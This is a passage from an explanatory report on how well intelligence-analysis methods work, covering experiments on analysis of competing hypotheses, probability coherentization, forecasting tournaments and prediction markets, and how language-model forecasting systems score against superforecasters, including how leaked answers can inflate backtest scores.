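A manager who read these papers would probably have been more impressed by the ACH group's, which were more thorough in most of the ways a reviewer would check. But the ACH group's papers were far more likely to leave out the tribes' sizes. Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

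Most of the ACH group also broke the method's central rule. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by the inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tested what happens when an agency trains analysts in ACH and tells them to use it, not the method as Heuer designed it. There is no obvious reason to think that following the rule would have made the analysts more accurate, because it discards useful information.

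### Tests with other people and other problems

*Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) reports the most encouraging experiment for ACH. Participants judged three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, using sixty items of evidence that arrived in batches of fifteen. They tended to give more weight to evidence that fitted their existing beliefs, a form of confirmation bias. ACH reduced this tendency in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The experiment was one of the smallest on ACH, with only 24 participants, so either result could be due to chance.

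In *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Whitesmith (2020) tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. She based her scenario on the real intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the tendency to give information extra weight because of when it arrives. Her groups were fairly small, so she could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants' view of a piece of information depended most on whether they thought the source might be lying.

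A larger experiment addressed the complaint that real evidence does not come with exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check that rated one of these possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with reliability codes like NATO's. Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they attached to each phrase and code. The cases had no true answer, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether each participant's judgements were consistent with one another and with the probabilities they had given earlier.

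ACH did not make participants' judgements more consistent. Their probabilities for "gang member" and "street artist" should have added up to 100%, but the average total was between 113% and 121%, depending on the strength of the evidence, and ACH made no significant difference. Some cases were mirror images, so the answers to them should have been too. Those answers were off by 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

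Both groups were also far more cautious than the numbers they had given at the start justified. Applying Bayes' rule to those numbers gave probabilities that were on average 33 points away from 50%, but their own answers, corrected for the inflated totals, were only 13 points away. The ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. An informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should count for nothing, but they gave such an informant about a third as much weight as one they considered certain to be right. The other group may have made the same mistake, but only the ACH group rated individual items.

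Karvetski and Mandel summarise a related experiment, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, in which people acting as analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The averages of their answers were more accurate before they used it. The ACH users also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, even more so when the researchers made the overlap easier to notice. In real analysis, this would mean counting one source twice because two reports repeat it.

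More recent work has tested parts of the method. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 students and staff at a British university a problem with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence that were already rated. Hypothesis A had more evidence for it than B (9 points to 6), but also more against it (10 points to 4), so anyone who counted only the support would choose A. Of the people who saw the usual ACH layout, with hypotheses as columns, 62% chose A, compared with 67% of those who read plain text and 39% of those who saw a table with hypotheses as rows. Perhaps people find it easier to take in everything about one hypothesis when they can read along a row.

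The same paper reports a study in which 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets were given similar problems in the ACH layout. About 66% weighed the evidence for and against a hypothesis, 19% relied only on evidence for it, and 15% relied only on evidence against it, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when they learned that the evidence behind it came from less credible sources. Only a third of those who relied on evidence against did so, but there were just nine people in that group.

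Dhami and colleagues conclude that most of these analysts did not have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. The study supports only a narrow version of that claim. The analysts received a finished table, so they could not overlook a hypothesis or interpret an ambiguous report in favour of their own view. The study also had no comparison group without a table. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the paper's studies is a direct test of ACH.

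### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the fifty analysts' answers with arithmetic. They began with coherentization, which replaces a person's probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the axioms of probability. Here the axioms require the four tribes' probabilities to add up to 1. The nearest set is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original numbers.

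Suppose an analyst gives the tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The smallest correction takes 0.05 from each, leaving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. (If this would push a number below zero, that number becomes zero and the others fall by more.) A simpler method is to divide each number by the total, which gives about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25.

The researchers then averaged the corrected answers across analysts. The table shows the average error per tribe. For comparison, it also shows the error from answering 25% for every tribe and the error from answering with each tribe's share of the population, neither of which requires any analysis.

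| Answers | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| ACH group | 26 |
| Group without ACH | 21 |
| Both groups, as given | 23 |
| Both groups, coherentized | 15 |
| Both groups, divided by their total | 13 |
| All fifty coherentized and averaged | 9 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 |
| The tribes' population shares | 10 |

Coherentization removed 35% of the error, and averaging all fifty corrected answers brought the reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. By comparison, ACH had no measurable benefit. Coherentization helped the ACH group more than the other group, because more of the ACH group's error came from probabilities that added up to more than 100%. After the correction, there was practically no difference between the groups.

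These gains look less impressive beside the last two rows. After coherentization, the typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than answering 25% for every tribe, and the average of all fifty analysts was barely more accurate than copying out the population figures. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduces the error by a similar amount, since the averages all move towards the middle. But averaging more analysts' judgements also brought the tribes closer to the correct order, which did not happen with random numbers.

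An agency could use coherentization without knowing how its past forecasts turned out, which is an advantage over the recalibration that Mandel and Barnes tried on the Canadian forecasts. But it only works when an analyst has judged several related possibilities, and it does not guarantee good calibration. An analyst who gives an event a 95% chance of happening and a 5% chance of not happening is coherent but may still be badly overconfident. The trial used only one problem, so the gains might be much larger or smaller on others.

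### The case for ACH

Heuer claimed that ACH improves the odds of a correct answer, though he did not promise one. He said it leaves an audit trail, so colleagues who disagree can find the exact cell of the table where their judgements differ. He also thought that it makes analysts take more hypotheses seriously. For example, before India tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, US intelligence agencies had reported no sign that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that ACH would have led analysts to consider that India was hiding its preparations, and to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence if it was.

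Some evidence supports analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a January 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage. Pirolli and colleagues describe a study in which six US naval reservists considered more hypotheses when they used ACH software than when they worked in their normal way.

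Defenders can also say that the experiments were short and artificial. The fifty British analysts had four ready-made hypotheses, complete evidence and a captive who had taken a truth serum. Mandel and colleagues answer that real problems are harder, and they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a murky one. This is a good answer about the scoring but a less convincing one about the rest of the method. ACH might be useful mainly because it gets people to think of a hypothesis they would have missed or to notice that evidence is missing, and a problem that supplies all the hypotheses and evidence cannot show that benefit.

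The audit trail is less useful than it seems. In the British trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match their own tables. Heuer advises analysts in that situation to go back and add whatever the table left out. If they don't, a reviewer who studies the table will see reasoning that did not produce the conclusion.

Heuer claims that ACH usually makes people less sure of their favourite answer. That would improve calibration for overconfident people like Friedman's officials, but worsen it for underconfident people like the Canadian analysts. Extra doubt would not have helped in the graffiti cases either, because both groups were already too cautious. None of the experiments described here compared ACH users' probabilities with real events, so they cannot settle whether ACH improves calibration.

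On balance, the evidence is against tallying scores, but it does not settle whether the earlier steps help. An agency could reasonably keep the group discussion of hypotheses and the search for missing evidence, and replace the scores with explicit priors and Bayes' rule.

### Software for ACH

Pirolli and colleagues tested a program that displayed the ACH table, sorted the evidence and added up the inconsistencies. Their participants were 25 students in an intelligence class at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Twelve used the program and thirteen used ACH on paper. Both groups worked on two cases, with time limits of 45 and 75 minutes.

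The program made no significant difference to how many hypotheses or how much evidence the students considered. On the longer case, students using the program listed an average of 4.3 hypotheses and 19.4 items of evidence, compared with 3.8 and 21.1 for those working on paper. The students using the program found the work less demanding, rating the workload 3.9 out of 7 compared with 5.1. Both groups gave ACH 4.1 out of 5 when asked whether it could help analysts do their jobs. Pirolli and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's conclusions were correct.

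A language model could suggest hypotheses, rate the evidence and criticise the finished table. If it only filled in the usual ratings, the analyst would have a professional-looking table in seconds, but the method would still leave out prior probabilities and ignore supporting evidence. The model might be more useful if it helped estimate how probable each item of evidence is under each hypothesis and ordinary software did the arithmetic. The result would still depend on the quality of those estimates, and on someone noticing when two reports come from the same source.

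Official handbooks endorsed ACH, students liked it, and it made analysts' written work more thorough, but it did not improve their accuracy in the British trial. Praise from users and tidier reasoning would therefore be poor grounds for adopting an AI version.

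## What did forecasting tournaments find, with and without machine help?

Forecasting tournaments test forecasts against real events, which the ACH experiments did not do. People give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournament began in 2011 with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts on the same questions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock.

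### How the tournament worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Forecasters answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked. They were scored with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, a 50% forecast scored 0.5, while a 90% forecast scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it did not.

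The forecasters were volunteers, not working analysts. All had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. They received $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy, but leader boards showed them their own scores and those of the best forecasters in their group. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of these volunteers and more than 150,000 forecasts, reports that some people were consistently better than others, and that the better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

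### Training, teams and superforecasters

Mellers and her colleagues assigned forecasters to groups at random, so they could measure what helped. Some forecasters took a 45-minute course in probability that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

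In the second year, the researchers also put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year in five teams of twelve. They called these sixty people superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
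| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and working in a team lowered scores by about 18%. Trained teams scored 28% lower than untrained individuals. People chose which questions to answer, so these raw averages may partly reflect easier questions, but the benefits remained when the researchers adjusted for question difficulty.

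The training effect also lasted. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the project for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used in each explanation they wrote. Only the use of comparison classes, or base rates, was associated with significantly better forecasts. The political part of the course, on topics such as powerful individuals and the rules of institutions, showed no such link. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the British ACH trial, in which most of the analysts who used ACH left out the base rates.

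The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that top performers held their lead two years in a row. If they had merely been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. Superforecasters also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they had excellent teammates. The researchers did not have a similar group of top performers work alone, so it is hard to say how much of the lead came from talent, effort or teammates.

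Training improved both resolution and calibration in both years. Teamwork improved resolution in both years but calibration only in the second. These results are better than those of the Canadian calibration course or Friedman's two-minute text, which seem mainly to have made people less certain. Untrained forecasters were somewhat overconfident, and trained ones less so. Calibration was worst at 100%. When people said 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues blame a failure to update forecasts. The superforecasters were the best calibrated, though the researchers attribute much of their accuracy to better resolution.

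Even good methods produce bad scores on some questions. One question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31.

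### Combining forecasts, and why extremizing can help

The Good Judgment Project submitted aggregated forecasts, each combining several volunteers' probabilities into one. Its best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and then extremized the result, pushing the combined probability away from 50%. A simple average doesn't require a record of forecasters' past performance, but weighting them by skill does, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) note in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*.

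Making an average forecast more extreme can improve it even though the individuals are already overconfident, because an average of many people's probabilities is often underconfident even when most of the people are not. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) attributes this partly to the fact that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence justifies 95%, a person can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by much more, so random mistakes pull the average towards the middle. Using the median instead of the mean avoids this problem.

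The other explanation is that each forecaster knows only some of the evidence and is less certain as a result. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each reads two reports. Each report is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as it is if the event is not. By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so both forecasters arrive at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Their average is of course 69% too. What they ought to conclude together depends on how many different reports they have read between them:

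| Reports they have in common | Different reports in all | Average forecast | Forecast from all the reports | Value of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 69% | 69% | 1 |
| One | 3 | 69% | 77% | 1.5 |
| None | 4 | 69% | 84% | 2 |

The last column refers to the formula Mandel and Barnes used to recalibrate the Canadian forecasts, applied here to the average. If the two forecasters have read the same reports, *a* should be 1, which means no extremizing, because any adjustment would count the same evidence twice. If they have read entirely different reports, *a* should be 2.

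Choosing better weights cannot solve this. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that when forecasts differ, no body of information would lead someone to their weighted average, even if each forecast is what someone would conclude from some body of information.

Moving an average away from 50% is also only a rule of thumb. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* gives the more exact version, which is to move it away from the prior probability. Suppose the base rate for a coup is 10%, and two forecasters have each raised their estimate to 25% based on separate reports. Each report triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. Pushing the 25% average away from 50% with *a* = 2 would return it to the 10% base rate. In other cases it is better to pull an average towards the middle, a possibility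 that *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) discusses.

An agency therefore needs to know how much its analysts' sources overlap before using the tournament's formula. If ten analysts have all read the same cable and agree at 70%, their combined forecast may deserve no more confidence than one analyst's. If they all get their background from the same AI search tool, their evidence will probably overlap more than before, making extremizing riskier. Discussion has a similar effect, because once a team has shared its information, its members' forecasts already reflect most of it.

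### The intelligence community's own prediction market

From 2010, US intelligence agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network. People in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays one point trades at 0.60, the price implies a probability of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the agencies' market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

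The Good Judgment Project's best aggregation method beat the intelligence analysts' prediction market, and this result is the source of a popular claim that superforecasters with no access to secrets beat analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by the research firm Arb Research, found that the project won partly because it had a better way of combining forecasts. When its volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

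Stastny and Lehner also had their 99 questions posted on this market to compare its accuracy with that of the intelligence reports. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the outcome, while the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports were 42 points away. The market was also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.047 against 0.097, though it too overestimated how often the events would happen.

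Neither result is impressive, because so few of the events happened that answering 0% every time would have been off by only about 18 points on average. Average distance is a crude measure because it rewards extreme answers, but the market also beat the reports on the Brier score. Mandel (2019) calculated scores of 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the inferred forecasts, on the 0-to-1 scale, in *Too soon to tell*.

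Newer information probably explains little of the market's lead, though traders might have had some because the market opened each question at least 13 days after the report came out. When the readers revised their inferences to account for current events, their average error fell only from 42 to 39 points. The market's lead was also largest on the questions with the shortest delays.

Mandel's more damaging objection was that the five readers, working alone, did as well as the market when they made their own forecasts. Before they saw the reports, their forecasts scored 0.194, practically the same as the market. After reading the reports they scored 0.150, slightly better than the market, although that difference could be chance. They did worse than the market only when they had to guess the probabilities implied by the reports. Mandel also pointed out that market traders volunteered, chose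 their own questions and saw their results, all of which might make them more accurate than analysts writing assigned reports.

Lehner and Stastny (2019) defended the method in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*. They argued that the correlation Mandel found between the readers' own forecasts and their inferences did not prove bias, because any two sets of forecasts about the same events will be correlated. For example, someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies the figures from a weather site will produce two similar lists without any bias in the copying.

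To allow for this, they compared each reader's inferences with the other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 between a reader's inferences and the same reader's own forecasts. From the difference, they estimated that personal opinion accounted for about 12% of the variation in the inferences. They said they had set out to measure the reports as readers understood them, not the probabilities the reports' writers had in mind.

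The reply weakens Mandel's argument from the correlation, but it does not explain why the readers' own forecasts matched the market. The reports may have contained worse forecasts than the market's, or their authors may have made good forecasts but expressed them in vague language. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the authors for numerical forecasts. Mandel's proposed test would distinguish between them by giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

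In 37 cases in the study, a reader finished a report and moved their forecast in the opposite direction from the one they thought the report implied. The new forecast was more accurate in 32 of those cases. This is a good sign for written analysis, because the readers seem to have found useful evidence in the reports even when they rejected the conclusions.

Prediction markets need not be as poorly calibrated as this one appeared. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports an average calibration error of under one percentage point across 1,141 questions over twelve years. Hypermind produced those figures about its own market, and 99 questions are too few to measure calibration that precisely.

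The agencies' market closed for lack of funding in 2020. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports had only ever cited it 10 to 20 times. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why crowd forecasts had not caught on. Sixty per cent cited bureaucratic politics, and 56% cited a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or a lack of transparency, so making the market easier to use would probably not have kept it open.

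### SAGE and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

In 2017 IARPA began a second programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to test whether machines could improve on crowds of people. One of the competing systems was SAGE, which Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*. Its machine forecasts came from statistical models, not language models. For example, if a question asked about the price of oil, the software would find past prices, extend the trend and calculate the probability of each possible answer.

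SAGE showed these forecasts to people, who could accept or ignore them, and afterwards added them to the aggregate. In the best version, a model's forecast counted as much as eight average people's forecasts on questions with a suitable run of past data, and as much as four on other questions.

The trial ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. The 547 SAGE participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first saw charts of past data, the second saw the charts and a model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the model. Charts were available for only 177 of the questions. IARPA's evaluators ran a separate comparison group of 538 people from the same pool, who used a different website with neither charts nor models.

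SAGE's best aggregate scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, and the best human-only aggregate scored 0.3398. That is an improvement of about 10%, but very little of it came directly from adding machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues worked backwards to see where it arose:

| Change to the human-only aggregate | Share of the full gain reached |
|---|---|
| SAGE's formula for combining people's forecasts | 31% |
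| The same, plus forecasts from SAGE's participants | 97% |
| The same, plus the models' own forecasts | 100% |

The middle step is hard to interpret. Some of SAGE's participants had seen model forecasts, which may have made them more accurate. But SAGE's best aggregate used forecasts from both groups, 1,085 people, while the human-only aggregate used only 538, so some of the gain may have come from having twice as many forecasters. In the first step, the formula differed from the others mainly by extremizing less. Perhaps these paid participants had less separate information than the Good Judgment Project's enthusiasts, but the trial did not test that.

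In a more direct comparison, limited to questions that the strongest model covered, aggregates from people who had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than aggregates from people who had not. Adding the models' forecasts to the aggregate improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

Typical individuals gained little or nothing. The next table gives scores adjusted for question difficulty, where zero is average and lower is better.

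| | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only group | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 | 0.958 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 | 0.987 |
| Charts and model forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 | 1.143 |
| Charts and adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 | 0.989 |

The human-only group had the best mean and median scores. The groups with models did better only at the 25th percentile, which marks off the best quarter of scores. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled people, who know when to trust them, but not average ones. That is plausible, but the group with the best 25th percentile also had the widest spread, so the models may have improved some forecasts and worsened others. A stronger test would identify skilled forecasters from earlier questions and then show model forecasts to a random half of them.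 Being able to adjust the model also made no clear difference, and people rarely used the option.

The models were more accurate than the average person, though slightly less accurate than the best combination of forecasts from people who had not seen them. The models and the crowd also tended to do well on different questions (their performance had a correlation of only 0.3), so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. When the researchers randomly deleted many of the human forecasts, adding the models prevented much of the resulting loss of accuracy in the aggregate. That could matter more to an agency than a small gain in accuracy, since it has many questions and few analysts. The models' worst errors mostly came from faulty data, which staff could often find only by tracing the figures back to their source by hand.

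Because the trial's main results are Brier scores, they do not reveal whether seeing a machine's forecast made people better calibrated.

### Tools that got people to do more work

Another team in the competition gave forecasters tools for searching and tracking information, according to the workshop paper *Task-offload Tools Improve Productivity and Performance in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Juvina, Larue and colleagues, 2020). Forecasters could search recommended databases, save a search to repeat every six hours, and set alarms. An alarm might alert a forecaster that a key statistic or the crowd's average had changed, and suggest a new forecast.

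The 319 people who used at least one of these tools were more accurate than the 519 who used none, and they made more forecasts on a wider range of questions. But people chose whether to use the tools, and keen forecasters may have been more likely to try them. The experiment included a group without access to the tools, but its data were not available when the researchers wrote the paper.

Juvina and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect by fitting two statistical models. In the first, motivated people used the tools, and the tools made them more accurate. In the second, the tools led people to do more work, and the work made them more accurate. The second model fitted the data slightly better, and in the first the direct link from tools to accuracy was not significant. As Juvina and colleagues partly acknowledge, a slightly better fit does not establish whether tool use or effort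 came first. Still, their explanation agrees with the Good Judgment Project's finding that frequent updating goes with accuracy. It also suggests that an AI tool that offers a finished answer may remove an analyst's reason to look again, whereas an alarm that sends the analyst back to a neglected question adds work.

### What scores made possible

All the Good Judgment Project's forecasters could see their Brier scores, so its experiments had no group without feedback to compare them with. Mellers and colleagues think the feedback helped. They note that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all regularly learn whether they were right, are also well calibrated.

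Feedback alone was evidently not enough. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had spent a year in the tournament scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the experienced forecasters scored 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33. Chang and colleagues found that practice helped only when people concentrated on their questions and returned to them often. Forecasters could tell from their scores how well they were doing but not what to change, and the training gave them something to try.

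The scores were at least as useful to the organisers, who needed them to identify the superforecasters, give better forecasters more weight, and work out how far to extremize. Benjamin and colleagues ran a simulation in which they repeatedly dropped the least accurate forecasters and limited the number of people on popular questions. The Brier score improved from 0.397 to 0.375 using only 38% of the forecasts. Dropping forecasts at random made the score slightly worse.

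Scores were also needed to judge the machines. The SAGE team had 28 candidate models and could not tell at first which were best, because performance varied so much from question to question. The rankings settled only after several months, when enough questions had been resolved. An agency that buys an AI tool will face the same delay in learning how well it works, and will never learn this unless it records its analysts' probabilities and later checks them against what happened.

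Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, observe that US intelligence agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates, and argue that they could. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many officials preferred to have experts review past work critically. They warn that experts in other fields who rely on such reviews alone often learn the wrong lessons.

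## How accurate and well calibrated are AI forecasts on their own?

Unlike SAGE's statistical models, systems built on language models can attempt nearly any question, including one-off political events with no data series. In public tests during 2026, the best of these systems scored about as well as the best human forecasters. The tests measure overall accuracy better than calibration, and they don't measure whether people forecast better when they can consult such a system.

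### How a forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system its authors built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research each question separately. Each copy searches news sources, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and eventually gives a probability. The ten answers often differ, because one copy may miss an important article and another may start from the wrong base rate. Another copy, called the supervisor, reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. Its revised probability replaces the average of the ten only if it reports high confidence in the revision. Finally, a formula moves the result further from 50%.

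The table gives Brier scores for different versions of the system on 498 past questions from ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. All Brier scores in this section use the 0-to-1 scale.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Without search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs plus the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs, after the final formula | 0.1076 |
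| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

Search and averaging both helped, but it is less clear whether the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues also report 0.1076 for the complete system, so the supervisor may add little once the formula is applied. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a similar supervisor on a different system, and in preliminary tests it did worse than a plain average.

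### What Platt scaling does to a probability

The final formula is a form of Platt scaling, a standard method of recalibration. The version here is the same formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian forecasts, with *a* set to √3, or about 1.73. Suppose the system arrives at 70%, which means odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 4.34 to 1, and the new probability is:

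4.34 / (4.34 + 1) ≈ 0.81

The system therefore reports 81%. In the same way, it changes 30% to 19%, 60% to 67% and 95% to 99.4%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% cuts the squared error from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens and raises it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it does not. The change therefore improves the average score only if events the system puts at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

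Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it does not affect resolution. The whole improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076 must come from lower calibration error, which was therefore at least 0.0064 before scaling. The square root of 0.0064 is 0.08, so the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was at least eight percentage points.

Alur and colleagues think the models are too cautious, probably because companies train them on human ratings of their answers. They say a model will often answer 60% when 85% would be right, or 95% when the outcome is already certain. But scaling would also have improved the superforecasters' median, with a best value for *a* of 1.72, so some of the caution probably comes from combining forecasts. The best value for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, which suggests it was more underconfident than the superforecasters' median.

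### How leaked answers inflate scores

The system's lead over the superforecasters on these questions was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.15). The superforecasters answered before the outcomes were known, whereas the system answered afterwards, in what researchers call a backtest. A backtest is fair only if the system can't find out what happened.

Answers can leak through a model's training data, so researchers try to use models whose training ended before the events being forecast. Answers can also leak through searches, even with a date limit, because web pages change after publication. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about shares in Tapestry, a fashion company, with a cut-off of July 2024. The service returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. A search with the same cut-off for a chess player's rating returned a Wikipedia page that included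 his results from 2025.

A few leaked answers can change the result of a close comparison. A system otherwise exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would have scored 0.1076 if 3% of the answers had leaked to it.

Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results leaked information. The share of questions affected could be higher, since each question involves many searches, but the leaks seem to have made little difference. When the researchers removed the results an automatic checker had flagged, the score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161 (both for a version without the supervisor or scaling). However, the checker missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in a sample of 502 search records.

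Leaked information was a much worse problem for another model in the same study, OpenAI's OSS-120b. The researchers found that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions in a set taken from prediction markets. Before they found this, the model had appeared to beat all the others on that set, scoring 0.1076 when the next best scored 0.1195.

Forecasting events that have not happened yet avoids the problem. In a live trial in August 2025, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 on 64 prediction-market questions, compared with 0.1111 for the market prices (lower is better). Sixty-four questions are too few to show which was better. In a larger backtest on 322 actively traded markets, the prices did better, scoring 0.1106 to the system's 0.1258.

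### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench's leaderboard uses forecasts made before anyone knows the answers, so, as Epoch AI notes, the models cannot have seen those answers in training. Half the questions in each round are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who took part once, in July 2024.

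In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time. "Parity" here means that the test did not find a clear difference. This doesn't show that there is no difference, because a test with too few questions could also fail to find one. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, researchers would need to choose the largest gap that doesn't matter and show that the true gap is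 very probably smaller. The institute says that its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also moved slightly ahead of them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because they often concern novel events. This was earlier than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey published in February, in which the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

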